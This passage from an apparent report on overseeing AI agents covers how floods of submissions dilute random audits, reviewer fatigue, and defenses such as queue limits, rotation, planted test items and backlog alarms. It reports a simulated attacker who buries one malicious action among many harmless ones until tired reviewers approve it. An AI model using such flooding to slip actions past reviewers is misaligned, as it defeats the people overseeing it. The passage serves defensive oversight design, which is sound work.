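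A flood weakens random audits if the number of audits is fixed. Doubling the number of items then halves the audit rate from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 acts falls from 56% to 33%. Auditing a fixed share of each source's items avoids this, but a flood then gives the auditors more work, so the source's submissions need a limit. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers. If that were a random sample, the chance of catching at least one of 20 harmful acts would be less than 0.2%. Reviewers look mainly at what monitors flag, so the real chance depends on the monitors.

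### Protecting reviewers' attention

Similar limits could protect people, but few have been properly tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates long-running agents, and that researchers often assume the findings carry over to them.

| Protection | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Limit on each reviewer's queue | In a simulation only |
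| Rotation between tasks | Not with reviewers of AI agents |
| Planted test items | In routine use at airports, and in Anthropic's one-off experiment |
| Alarms on the backlog | Proposed, without a test |

*Oversight Has a Capacity* also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. The simulated reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly and then began to tire. When the monitor escalated 88% of harmless actions, the malicious action had a 40% chance of approval among 50 harmless ones. When it escalated only 26%, the attack never worked with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy, so escalating less raised the number of harmless actions the attacker needed but did not prevent the attack. These results depend on the assumed decline in attention, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that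 assuming a perfect start is too generous.

A limit on the queue would stop the load from reaching that point, provided the system holds whatever does not fit.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's changes, and having a second person look at long runs of approvals. They tested neither idea, and rotation might backfire. Studies of radar operators found that they detect less the longer they watch, but *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that mammogram readers mostly improved as they went on. One likely reason is that a radar signal soon disappears, while a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants. Reviewers of agents' work might also benefit more from setting their own pace than from changing tasks often.

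Planted test items have the longest record. Airports around the world project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures their performance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites a proof that occasional deliberate violations can keep an inspector honest when inspection takes effort that nobody else can see.

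*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends measuring the effect of load by comparing what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what careful reviewers find when they have enough time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes counting the planted flaws that get past both monitors and people, but says that no company has published such a test of its human safety reviewers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that results from planted flaws apply only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

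A backlog alarm detects overload whether the cause is an attack or ordinary growth. Ndichu and colleagues suggest that each security team set one tolerance for undecided alerts and another for lost accuracy. An alarm can also track how long items wait. If a reviewer receives 15 items an hour and clears 12, as in the earlier example, an alarm set at a one-hour wait would go off after about four hours.

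An alarm based on queue length may not go off if reviewers approve everything at a glance, because the queue stays short. The operator therefore also needs to track how long reviewers spend on each item and what share of planted test items they catch. A sudden fall in either would be a reason to slow the agents down, even if the queue is empty.
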